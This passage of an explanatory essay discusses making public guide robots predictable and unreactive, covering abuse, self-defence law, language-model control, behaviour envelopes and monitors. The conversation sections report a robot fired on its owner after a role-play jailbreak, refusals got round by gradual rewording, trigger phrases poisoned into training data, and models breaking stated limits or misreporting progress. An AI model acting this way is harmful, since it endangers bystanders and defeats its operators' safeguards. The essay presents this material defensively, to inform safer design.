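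Another worry is that robots that put up with anything teach people to behave badly. Strait and colleagues raise the possibility that abusing a robot with a female appearance could reinforce an abuser's stereotypes about women, but their data do not show whether it does. They chose 40 Twitter users who had written to one of two well-known robots, half of them abusively, and read 50 other tweets by each. Among users who had abused a robot, 15% of these other tweets were abusive, compared with 3% among the rest. The robots need not have caused this difference. People who are aggressive in general may also be aggressive to robots, or the abusers may have been in a bad mood that week.

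Even if passivity does encourage abuse, retaliation would help only if the threat of it deterred people, which it is unlikely to do. Most people who meet a public robot are meeting it for the first time and don't know how it reacts. Those who do know may push it to see the reaction. The Saratov video spread widely and drew jokes and even admiration, and a teenager with friends and a phone might take it as encouragement to provoke a robot.

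The deterrent would also have to be very strong. As a hypothetical example, if one push in 1,000 injures somebody because the robot falls, and one retaliation in 100 injures somebody, a robot that hits back every time causes 11 injuries per 1,000 pushes instead of 1. Retaliation would then have to prevent more than 10 out of every 11 pushes, or about 91%, to reduce injuries. The real rates may differ, but retaliation can reduce injuries only if it is almost harmless or deters nearly everyone, and people are unlikely to be deterred by a harmless blow.

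The argument against passivity therefore supports responding to abuse in some way, but gives little support to hitting back. A robot can leave, call staff and record what happened, and the operator can ban a repeat offender or bill them for repairs. These responses protect the machine and show that abuse has consequences, which a person decides on afterwards.

### What self-defence law would permit

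The law sometimes allows people to use force to protect themselves or their belongings, which raises the question of whether a robot may do the same. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) consider the reverse question of when a person may lawfully use force against a robot, and how designers can prevent such situations.

One paper describes every case of self-defence by three parts: the threat, the protector and the one protected. When someone fights off a mugger, the parts are (human, human, self). The paper concerns cases where a person defends themselves against a robot, or (robot, human, self). Under two principles of American law that decide such cases, the protector must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be in proportion to the threat.

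A person can reasonably but wrongly believe that a robot is a threat. In one of the paper's invented cases, a robot quietly follows a tired person home at night, keeping what its designers consider a polite distance, and then speeds up to overtake. In another, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and enters a "safe mode" by sitting down, and the sudden movement frightens the person further. Zhu and colleagues argue that force could be justified in both cases, though neither robot is dangerous. They think courts should accept a wider range of fears as reasonable because most people know little about robots.

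A robot is property and has no right of self-preservation, so proportionality heavily favours the person, who may be justified in destroying a robot in response to a fairly small threat. The paper's first recommendation is that companies say publicly that a person's wellbeing always counts for more than the robot's in a physical conflict, even if the robot is destroyed. This would not justify vandalism, because a teenager who walks up to a guide robot and shoves it for an audience has no reasonable belief that it is about to hurt him.

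Under these principles, a robot that somebody pushes may not use force to defend itself. The push threatens only property, and the law does not recognise a robot as having a self to protect. Owners have some right to defend their property against other people, but that right belongs to a human who can judge the situation and answer for the result. Zhu and colleagues do not extend it to a machine acting for its owner. They leave the question of robots as protectors to future work and expect any justification for a robot's use of force to be much narrower than a person's.

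Under these American principles, even a person in Syoma's place would have had a weak claim to self-defence. Force used after the danger has passed legally counts as revenge, and several seconds had gone by since a light push. The customer would have had a better claim, because the robot was coming at him with its legs swinging. A robot that retaliates may therefore give the person who provoked it a lawful reason to hit harder.

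The paper also cites an old case, Rowe v. United States. Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then came at him with a knife. Stepping back restored Rowe's right to defend himself, because people widely understand it as leaving the fight. Robots have no such shared signals yet, and Zhu and colleagues recommend research into whether any could be established. Backing slowly away seems a promising candidate, because people already know what it means and it reduces the danger even if they miss the signal.

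The proposal has limits as a guide to engineering. Its scenarios are hypothetical, self-defence law varies from place to place, and a robot's planner cannot compute on the spot what a court would later consider "reasonable". Even so, engineers can apply its practical lesson that whatever a robot does after a provocation should not look like the start of an attack.

### A graded response to the teenager

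The teenager pushes the guide robot as it heads to the pharmacy. His friends are watching, and the nearest employee is two floors up. The following sequence draws on the evidence above, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

1. **At the first push, the robot locks its wheels, waits two seconds and carries on at half speed if the way is clear.** The push may have been an accident, and the pause gives anyone who stumbled time to move. The robot makes no sound, so there is little for the friends to film. Half speed cuts its energy to a quarter in case the teenager steps in front of it.

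2. **At a second push within a minute, or if he blocks its path, the robot stops and speaks once.** It says "Please let me pass, I am guiding someone" at its normal volume. Pleading has a poor record, so it does not repeat itself or complain of pain, and it does not lecture him, since robots that admonish people bring problems of their own. The sentence is there for someone who hasn't understood what the robot is doing. It also answers the complaint that a courteous robot seems not to notice.

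3. **At the same moment, it alerts the employee and tells the visitor how to reach the pharmacy alone.** Help may take two or three minutes to arrive, so waiting for a third push would waste the time when it is most useful. A single touch does not trigger the alert, which keeps false alarms down. The directions matter because the visitor has done nothing wrong and should not have to stand in the middle of a quarrel.

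4. **If the pushing continues, the robot backs away slowly towards a staffed shop counter, provided the route is clear.** Withdrawal is the response with the best field evidence, and a slow retreat is hard to mistake for an attack. Speed would be a mistake here, because it could start a chase. There is a physical reason to leave too. If the wheels are locked and stand 25 centimetres from the robot's centre, a steady push of about 120 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres is enough to start tipping it over, and a determined teenager can manage that.

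5. **If the group surrounds it, the robot stays still with its wheels locked until the employee arrives or speaks through its loudspeaker.** Any movement could now hit someone. A human voice can reason with the group, ask if anybody is hurt and tell them that staff are on the way, and it makes clear that a person is responsible for the machine.

The robot never becomes more forceful, and it responds to a tenth push as it did to the fourth. It does not move towards the person pushing it, touch them or raise its voice. If that person falls or a child runs up, the robot's ordinary protective responses take over at once. The robot counts pushes and does not judge motives or recognise faces, so the sequence of responses is the same for everyone and staff can learn it in a minute. Testers can check it with measured pushes before the robot goes into service.

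The teenager can still exploit this design, because a few shoves will drive the robot away from its work. The operator has to address this using the robot's log. If the pushes cluster outside the cinema on Friday evenings, the operator can post an employee there or reroute the robot at those hours. This applies the forecasting idea from the shopping-centre study without keeping records on individuals.

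## Robots that take spoken and written instructions from strangers

Language gives strangers another way to change a robot's behaviour, and the size of the response is hard to predict from the size of the stimulus. A teenager who has been pushing a guide robot can also try talking to it. A robot with a fixed script would ignore most of what he said, but one that runs a language model might act on it. A single sentence could then send a 60 kg machine to the other end of the shopping centre, much farther than a push could move it.

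### From words to movement

Engineers connect language to movement in two main ways. In the first, a language model chooses among skills that the robot already has. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe how an early system called SayCan does this. It gives each available action a score and picks the highest:

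score = P(action's description | instruction) × P(robot can complete the action | its situation)

The language model supplies the first probability, which measures how well the action's description fits as a continuation of the instruction. Suppose a visitor tells the guide robot that she needs something for a headache. The model gives "lead her to the pharmacy" a probability of 0.7 and "lead her to the supermarket" 0.2. The robot has a 0.95 probability of completing either trip, so the scores are about 0.67 and 0.19, and it sets off for the pharmacy. Then the teenager calls out that the pharmacy is shut. If the software adds his remark to the same text, that alone might change the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, and the robot would turn round.

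Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a recent planner of this kind. It talks to people, plans multi-step tasks and leaves movement to a separate model or navigation program (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

The second way is to use a single vision-language-action model. According to Li and colleagues, one part of the model turns the camera image into lists of numbers, a language model processes these together with the numbers that represent the instruction, and a third part turns the result into motor commands. Because the network processes words and images together, writing in the camera's view can also influence how the robot moves. A prankster might try to exploit this by holding up a "Follow me" sign.

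One word can reverse the meaning of a request, so low reactivity to language needs its own conditions. Requests with the same meaning should lead to the same behaviour, and words from someone with no authority over the robot should not change its behaviour except to make it more careful.

### Chance and wording

A language model writes a reply one piece at a time. It gives every possible next piece i a score zᵢ, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws one at random:

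pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer sets the temperature, T. If only two continuations are possible and their scores differ by 2, the model picks the lower-scoring one 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2% of the time at 0.5. Some motion models also use chance. Li and colleagues describe flow matching, which starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into a movement.

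A robot that handles many requests will make even rare choices regularly. If a guide robot answers 200 requests a day and randomly picks an unsuitable action for 1% of them, it will pick at least one on 87% of days. The developer can remove this randomness by having the robot's language model always choose the most probable continuation. The robot will then respond the same way to identical input, but two visitors seldom phrase a request the same way.

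Rewording an instruction can greatly change how often a robot carries it out. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested two vision-language-action models in simulated tabletop tasks. One of them, π0.5, succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, while the more ordinary "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points in one task, and when a person speaks to a robot, the capitalization depends on the speech-recognition software.

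These are extreme cases that Watts and Cui searched for. They compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance alone should produce about 21 significant differences. But in tasks from the model's final training, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, which is far too many to be chance. In other tasks, only 5% did.

That lower figure is not reassuring, because a robot that ignores what people say is also insensitive to wording, and it is useless as a guide. In the familiar tasks, convoluted phrasing cut success from 97% to 47%. In the unfamiliar ones, success was about 50% with standard, natural and convoluted phrasing alike, though a search for the best wording raised it to 66%. Watts and Cui suggest that the model uses language only where training has taught it to. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which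 models did as well with nonsensical instructions as with sensible ones, because they were repeating memorised movements. This kind of robustness is also hard to reduce to one score, because two ways of measuring it disagreed in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of openly available robot models.

Success rates don't show what a robot does when it fails, which matters to the people near it. An arm that stays still when told to "switch on the hot plate" is merely unhelpful, but one that swings towards the wrong object could hit someone.

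A robot's misunderstanding of an instruction may arise late in processing. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the model could identify each task only from the wording. When the instructions were reworded, the language part of the network still represented the correct task, but the part that produces movement mishandled it. A robot could therefore repeat a request back correctly and then do something else.

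Watts and Cui propose rewriting each request before the robot moves. They scored thousands of phrasings and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". A second model then applies the rules once to each new request. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, this improved success by a relative 16% to 27% for naturally worded and convoluted requests. An operator can read such rules, and a robot could say the rewritten request aloud before acting on it. But no fixed rule suits every case. Adding the word "purple" to an instruction about an aubergine raised success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another.

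### Conversations, updates and promises

A language model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the same request can get a different answer in the twentieth exchange than in the first. People can use this to get around a refusal by gradually changing the request or presenting it as part of a story. In one widely shared video, a humanoid robot refused to shoot its owner with a BB gun, then fired at him after he asked it to play the role of a robot that wanted to.

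A long conversation can also go wrong without anyone meaning harm. A visitor might ask the guide robot to walk faster, then to take a short cut, then to wait by a fire door. Each request is reasonable, but together they leave the robot blocking an exit. One person's conversation can also affect the next person's. If the teenager spends five minutes persuading the robot that it is a pirate, it should not still be acting like one when the next visitor arrives. Clearing the conversation whenever the user changes prevents this, and limiting its length reduces the other problems.

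A model update can make the robot less predictable even if the new model is better on average. Suppose the old model handles 90% of requests correctly and the new one 95%. The new model's mistakes could all fall on requests that the old one handled correctly. One request in 20 would then have stopped working, and staff would have no way of guessing which. Experiments by Watts and Cui show how this might happen. Adding a colour to an instruction helped one model with objects whose names were missing from its training data, but it only made the other model, which was tested on different tasks, perform worse. Phrases recommended on a card beside the robot could therefore make it less reliable after an update.

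People also use what a robot says to predict what it will do. If it says "I'll wait here", a parent may let go of a child's hand. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning-action misalignment" for a mismatch between a robot's stated reasoning and its behaviour. The paper describes the problem without measuring how common it is, but it could plausibly arise when one model generates the robot's speech and another controls its movement.

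The talking model may also be wrong about the robot's progress. Hansen and Xu report that in Google's own tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly identified from video which fifth of a task the robot had reached in 57.4% of cases, which is better than competing models but far from reliable. A false announcement is worse for bystanders than no announcement, because it gives them a reason to stop watching the robot.

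### Dangerous requests

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups. **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation as well as on the robot's position and speed. For example, handing someone peanuts is harmless unless they are allergic. **Misalignment** is when the robot violates people's values even though the request was well meant. It includes rude gestures, as well as movements that frighten people because they are unpredictable. **Adversarial actors** misuse the robot or attack its software. They might edit a warning sign out of its camera images, or plant a harmless-looking phrase in its training data that later switches off cautious behaviour.

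A public robot receives instructions from well-meaning, careless and malicious people, and it often can't tell them apart. Someone who asks it to push a wheelchair out of the way may be a nurse, a careless shopper or a bully.

Azeem and colleagues included a similar request in their study, published in an academic journal in 2025. They told each of four chatbots available in December 2023 that it was controlling a robot with arms, and asked it to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Of the 31 harmful tasks on the list, HuggingChat rated 10 acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Microsoft's CoPilot 1. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission.

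Wording also affected the chatbots' answers. All four rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but two accepted a description of such an act, photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. When rating feasibility, the chatbots wrongly approved or rejected about a fifth of all tasks, harmful and harmless, if the researchers asked only about feasibility, and about an eighth if they also asked about acceptability.

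The chatbots in the experiment filled in a table rather than moving anything, the researchers ran each condition once, and the models are now several generations old. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often a current robot would obey such a request. The contrast between the label and the description is more informative, because strangers describe what they want and seldom label it as a crime. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reports that the researchers concluded that language models should not be the only systems controlling a physical robot.

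Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos based on hospital injury reports, with risks labelled by people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. They did worse on video, which is closer to what a robot receives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time the guide robot travels 75 centimetres, slightly more than its stopping distance from full speed.

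A further 164 images tested whether models stay within a robot's stated limits. A model might be told that it can't lift anything over 20 kg and then asked to point to the objects it can lift. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Pointing at a picture is easier than lifting, so these rates are a strong reason not to rely on limits that exist only as sentences in a model's instructions.

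These results date from September 2025, and Google says its newer models do better. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed once the area was clear. This is a company's account of its own product, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop when people enter the work area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

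### Who may command what

None of these benchmarks settles whose requests a robot should obey. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, makes a related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic: it doesn't address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. The operator has to decide that in advance. For the guide robot, the ranking could look like this:

| Who or what gives the instruction | What it can change |
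|---|---|
| Staff who have signed in with a key card | Destinations, working hours and no-go areas, but not the limits on speed and distance |
| The current user | The destination, a pause or the end of the trip |
| A bystander | A brief stop, a step aside or a call to staff |
| A sign or other writing in view | Nothing, unless it is a warning that the operator has registered, such as "wet floor" |

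A service robot should not accept a spoken claim of authority. A teenager can convincingly say that he is the manager, but he doesn't have the manager's key card. Anyone may stop the robot, because a bystander may have seen a danger that its sensors missed. A bystander's "stop" could last ten seconds, after which the robot checks that its path is clear and continues, so that the teenager can't end its work with one word.

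Within this ranking, strangers should choose from a short list of actions. The guide robot might offer to lead someone to any of 80 shops, give directions, wait, move aside or call staff. People can still speak freely, but the language model only matches what they say to an item on the list or to "none of these". The robot won't act on "Follow that woman", however cleverly the teenager phrases it, because following strangers is not on the list.

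The list makes misunderstandings milder and easier to catch, though it doesn't prevent them. Suppose the model picks the wrong item for 5% of requests. If the robot asks "To the pharmacy?" before it moves, and visitors notice nine out of ten mistakes, it sets off for the wrong place on 0.5% of requests. Taking a visitor to the wrong shop is a much smaller problem than moving in an unforeseen way. The list has to include "Call staff" because people will bring problems that nobody anticipated, such as a relative who feels faint.

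Separating speech from motion removes another weakness. The conversation should be able to start a movement only by selecting an item from the list, so that joking, arguing and role-play can't move the robot in any other way. Anything the robot says about its movements should come from the navigation planner, so that "I am turning left" reports a command the planner has already chosen rather than a language model's guess. Speech and motion still need to be synchronised, because if the announcement comes two seconds late, the robot has already turned. Sinha and colleagues warn that timing mismatches between layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone.

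### An even manner

Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so an angry message can draw a curt reply and an excited message an excited one. If a robot sets its speed, distance and volume to match its tone, a stranger's mood would then affect how it moves. The robot avoids this if it speaks at the same pace and volume to everyone, keeps the same distance, and does not mirror anger or excitement. In the café experiment with Pepper, observers felt safer when the robot stayed polite to a rude customer.

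An even manner also protects people from being treated differently because of who they are. In another part of their study, Azeem and colleagues had two older language models complete sentences about how a robot should behave towards various people. When asked which of six emotions the robot's face should show, Mistral 7B output disgust for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Iraqi people, and GPT-3.5 output sadness for people who were blind or paralysed. GPT-3.5 also predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stand far away, and it predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although the words refer to the same group.

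The researchers deliberately put these identities into the sentences, and newer models may answer differently. But a robot with a camera can infer such characteristics without anyone mentioning them. A designer who keeps the robot's expression and distance the same for everybody doesn't have to find out which groups the model treats badly.

A robot that responds the same way to every tone of voice can miss important information. A scream, for example, may be the first sign that its wheel is on somebody's foot. The robot should respond to a scream, but only by stopping or calling for help. No tone of voice should make it speed up, get louder or move closer to people. Some users will also find an unvarying voice cold, especially if they are upset. The robot can respond to their distress in words ("I've called someone to help you") without acting out an emotion.

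### Limits outside the model

Every measure so far that relies on a language model can fail if someone words an instruction the right way. The behaviour envelope therefore has to be enforced outside the model, by a simple program that checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the limit is 1 metre per second, the program reduces a command for 2 metres per second to 1. The program doesn't process language, so an argument for an exception can't change the limit.

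A second language model is a less dependable check. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge from recordings whether a robot has done its task. Using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their goals, they found that rewording the goal could change the verdict on the same behaviour from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help. These models were scoring robots for training, not guarding them, but a guard model that reads the request could have the same weakness.

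If a planner accepts one harmful request in 100 and an independent check misses one in 100 of those, one harmful request in 10,000 passes both. The rate stays close to one in 100 if the same wording gets past both the planner and the check.

Simple limits on speed, force and distance can't catch every harmful action. A robot could lead a lost child to the car park at half a metre per second, keeping its distance from everyone, without breaking any of them. Sinha and colleagues point out that guards for general-purpose robots may need an understanding as broad as the robot's own, which brings back the problem of prediction. The short list of actions reduces this difficulty because a guard needs less knowledge when the robot can do fewer things.

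### Fixed rules and judgement

Developers have begun to publish rules for models that control robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for one such model, requires customers to use discretion before putting it in public environments and forbids safety-critical uses, such as those where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This puts much of the responsibility on the operator. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on an earlier model, lists respectful dialogue and thinking about safety before acting among its aims, alongside separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions. These two aims are relevant to restraint, but they don't help a bystander predict what the robot will do next.

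Another approach gives the model a written constitution, a set of principles to consult when it judges a request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares models' judgements with and without a constitution, and examines the trade-off between specific and universal principles. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which the paper reproduces, show why this trade-off matters. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A guide robot that took this literally might grab a child running towards an escalator, but a restrained robot should not use force based on a guess. A robot with a constitution can also still behave unpredictably if its model interprets the principles inconsistently.

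Fixed rules make a robot easier to predict, and conversation can't change them, but they fail in cases that nobody listed. Azeem and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to take a photo to somebody and say that everything will be safe if they put $200 in its hand. In an office this sounds like blackmail, but in an art gallery it might be a sale. A fixed rule about this wording can't stop the blackmail without also blocking the sale. The robot needs judgement to take the context into account, but the evidence on rewording shows how easily that judgement can change.

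Fixed rules and a model's judgement can work together if the judgement can only make the robot more cautious. The rules list the actions the robot may take and set their limits. The model can decline a request, slow the robot down or call staff, but it can't add an action or raise a limit. If a lost child asks to be taken to the car park, the rules allow the trip, but the model can detect that the child is alone and call staff. If it fails to detect this, the robot is no more dangerous than it would be under the rules alone.

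This arrangement makes the worst case predictable, but visitors still can't predict every refusal. A visitor can be sure that the robot won't exceed walking pace, but she can't be sure that it will take her to the pharmacy. Refusals can also be unfair, since a biased model might turn down some groups more often than others. The robot should therefore offer to call staff whenever it declines a request, and log the request so that the operator can see who is refused and why.

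## Writing the two properties into technical requirements, standards and law

A shopping centre might order a guide robot that is "calm and predictable around customers". No robot can be shown to fail this requirement, because the shopping centre and the supplier can each decide afterwards what "calm" meant. A testable requirement specifies something measurable, a limit and when the limit applies. For example, if the requirement is "The robot never exceeds 1 metre per second", a single reliable reading of 1.1 shows that the robot has failed it.

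### A behaviour envelope for the guide robot

A **behaviour envelope** is the stated limits on speed, force, distance, speech and kinds of action that a robot must always stay within. The following envelope for the 60 kg guide robot is an example, and engineers would have to adjust the numbers to the building and its visitors.

| Quantity | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 m/s, and less when someone is near | Keeps the robot's kinetic energy to 30 joules |
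| Ordinary acceleration and braking | 0.25 m/s² | Gives someone walking close behind time to react |
| Emergency braking | 1.0 m/s², only when a collision is likely | Stops the robot quickly for a person ahead |
| Jerk in ordinary driving | 0.5 m/s³ | Prevents lurching |
| Driving force | 30 newtons | Keeps the robot from pressing hard on a trapped person |
| Distance | No forward movement if someone is less than 0.5 m ahead | Leaves room to turn or step back |
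| Loudness | 65 decibels at 1 m, whatever the background noise | Prevents a shouting match |
| Actions | Lead to a listed shop, give directions, wait, move aside, back away, call staff | Leaves nothing else for a stranger to trigger |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and bystanders see it as a lurch. With a limit of 0.5 metres per second cubed, the robot takes half a second to reach its full ordinary acceleration. Emergency braking needs a looser limit, because under this one the robot would take 2 seconds and 1.33 metres to stop from full speed, instead of 1 second and 0.5 metres. An emergency limit of 10 metres per second cubed would add only about 5 centimetres to the 0.5-metre stopping distance.

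The force limit follows from the robot's weight. Accelerating 60 kg at 0.25 metres per second squared takes 15 newtons, and the other 15 cover rolling resistance and gentle slopes. A robot with stronger motors could climb a steep ramp, but it could also push harder against a person it had pinned to a wall.

The envelope must also specify which activity may follow which. Suppose the robot has six states: waiting, guiding, paused, stopped for safety, withdrawing and under staff control. After a safety stop it may only pause, and it may start guiding again only when its path has been clear for two seconds. Staff can take control only when the robot is standing still, so that nobody sees its behaviour change while it is moving, and a light then shows that a person is driving. Six states allow 30 possible changes, so a designer can check each one by hand.

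### How close people may be at each speed

The speed limit has to depend on distance, because the robot needs room to stop. The separation distance S is how far away a person must be when the robot starts to react, if the robot is to stand still before the two meet:

S = vₕ (tᵣ + v/a) + v tᵣ + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, vₕ is the person's speed, tᵣ is the robot's reaction time and a is its braking rate. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops. The other two are how far the robot travels, first while reacting and then while braking.

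Safety calculations for industrial machinery commonly use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person, and we can allow another 0.1 seconds for a monitor to check the reading and apply the brakes.

| Robot's speed | Braking | Person walks | Robot travels | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2.08 m | 0.80 m | 2.9 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 1.28 m | 0.28 m | 1.6 m |
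| 1.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.28 m | 0.55 m | 1.8 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's walking, so the robot's stopping time matters most. Either halving its speed or doubling its braking rate saves half a second. But harder braking gives people behind the robot less time to react. A visitor following 0.4 metres behind at the same speed would walk into it after about 0.65 seconds, instead of 0.9 seconds with the gentler stop.

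These distances include no allowance for error. The robot's distance readings may be wrong by 0.1 metres, and a scanner near the floor detects a person's legs but not an arm stretched out 0.6 metres in front of them. Adding these 0.7 metres raises the separation distance to 3.6 metres at full speed and 2.3 metres at half speed.

Solving the formula for v gives the highest permitted speed when the nearest person is d metres away, after subtracting the margins:

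v = √(2.65 + 2d) − 1.9

The robot may travel at 1.0 metre per second when d is 2.9 metres, 0.68 when d is 2 metres and 0.26 when d is 1 metre, and it must stand still when d is about half a metre. The gradual slowing rule described earlier, which allowed full speed at 2 metres, therefore let the robot move too fast when somebody was walking straight towards it. The new limit is also less reactive, because an error of 0.1 metres in d changes the permitted speed by at most 0.05 metres per second, compared with 0.07 under the old rule.

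The distance d should be measured only to people ahead of the robot. Otherwise the robot would stop for the visitor it is guiding, who walks just behind it.

### Two rules in temporal logic

A robot could stay within all these limits and still be hard to predict, for example by zigzagging at half a metre per second. Engineers can write requirements about the order and timing of events in **temporal logic**, a notation for stating what must be true and when. The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at some moment". Numbers in brackets give a time window in seconds.

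One rule for the guide robot is: "After unexpected contact, the robot stops within 0.5 seconds and does not move towards the person." In temporal logic it becomes

□( c → ◇[0, 0.5] s ∧ □[0.5, 5.5] (u ≤ 0) )

Here c means that the robot's bumper has detected unexpected contact, s means that its wheels are still, and u is its speed towards the point of contact. The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and".

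Writing the formula exposes two gaps in the English sentence. The first is how long the robot has to keep away, which the formula sets at 5 seconds. The second is when the ban on moving towards the person starts. It can't start at the moment of contact, because a robot that has just bumped into somebody is still moving towards them until it stops. The formula allows the robot to back away, since u is then negative.

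It also shows that the robot can't always meet the rule. If the bumper takes 0.1 seconds to trigger the brakes, 0.4 seconds remain, and braking at 1 metre per second squared slows the robot by only 0.4 metres per second. The distance-based speed limit keeps the robot below 0.4 metres per second when it detects someone within 1.3 metres ahead. But if its sensors miss a person and it hits them at full speed, it will break the rule. The engineers must either fit brakes that can manage 2.5 metres per second squared after contact or accept a longer stopping time.

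Another rule makes turns easier to foresee: "The robot signals every turn for at least one second before it begins."

□( t → ■[0, 1] i )

Here t means that a turn is beginning, i means that the indicator on that side is on, and ■ means "at every moment in the past second". To meet this requirement, the navigation planner has to settle on a turn a second in advance, so the robot can't keep switching sides as it approaches the hurrying adult. If somebody steps into its path during that second, the robot has to brake instead of swerving.

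A program can check the log of every trip against such rules and calculate how close the robot came to breaking them. If the limit is 1.0 metre per second and the highest recorded speed is 0.93, the margin is 0.07 metres per second. If the margin shrinks after a software update, that is an early warning that the robot may break the limit.

Temporal logic also has limits. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies both rules, so the operator must also require it to do its job. And these formulas apply to one run at a time, whereas assessing reactivity means comparing what the robot did after a push with what it would have done without one. Computer scientists call a requirement on how runs compare a hyperproperty, and checking it takes a more elaborate logic and pairs of matched runs.

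A fixed ceiling on speed and volume is a practical substitute for requiring low reactivity directly. For example, the robot must not exceed half a metre per second or raise its voice above 65 decibels for ten seconds after any push. The robot can't escalate beyond this ceiling because it is the same after the tenth push as after the first. Predictability has no such substitute, because a formula can specify that an indicator lights up but not that a stranger understands it.

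### Holding a learned controller to the limits

Engineers can program these limits directly into a hand-written planner. A learned policy has no line of code that sets its top speed, so developers have to shape its behaviour during training or check its commands afterwards.

Mysore and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, shape it by adding a penalty to the training objective:

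penalty = λ₁ ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ + λ₂ ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s. The first part discourages abrupt changes in action from one moment to the next. The second discourages different actions in s and in s′, a randomly chosen state almost identical to s. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much smoothness counts compared with doing the task.

Like the smoothness penalty described earlier, this does not guarantee how the robot will behave at any particular moment, because the policy can still incur a penalty to gain a larger reward. A heavy penalty can also make the robot less likely to brake hard for a running child.

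*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, by Ornia and colleagues, describes a way to train an agent to maximise its reward minus a multiple of its entropy rate, the average uncertainty about its next state. By choosing the multiple, the developer decides how much reward to give up for regularity. If training succeeds, the robot's behaviour is more regular on average, though not necessarily foreseeable to a newcomer. If the state includes nearby people, whose movements are uncertain, the robot can also lower its entropy rate by taking an emptier corridor. That might be welcome, but it could mean a long detour for any visitor it is guiding.

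Only an independent monitor can enforce a hard limit. The monitor works like the program that caps a language model's speed commands, but its cap depends on the distance to the nearest person ahead. If the policy commands 1.0 metre per second when that person is 2 metres away, the monitor reduces the speed to 0.68 metres per second.

The monitor's guarantee holds only if the sensors detect the person, the brakes deliver 1 metre per second squared and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. A child running at 3 metres per second breaks the last condition. If the robot starts to react when the child is 2.9 metres away, it will still be moving at about 0.55 metres per second when they collide. The monitor doesn't prevent this collision, but it reduces the robot's kinetic energy at impact from 30 joules to 9. Where children are likely to run, the operator can have the monitor assume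 a higher approach speed, which makes the robot slower.

A monitor can also make a robot less predictable. If the policy repeatedly commands more speed and the monitor repeatedly reduces it, the robot surges and slows in ways that people nearby can't anticipate. Developers can reduce this by training the policy with the monitor switched on, so that it learns to stay within the limits, and by investigating frequent interventions as faults. On a humanoid, the monitor must be able to override the policy with a controlled crouch at any point in a stride.

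### ISO 13482, the standard for service robots

A manufacturer selling such a robot also has to consider external rules. The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which include mobile servants, robots that help a person move, and robots that carry people.

In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021), Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that this edition can't guarantee people's safety in public spaces. In their view, it rests on the implicit assumption that homes and offices present the same hazards as public spaces, and it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They say it neglects the crowds, social norms (such as how close to approach someone) and misbehaviour found in public spaces. They suggest either filling the gaps or writing a new standard.

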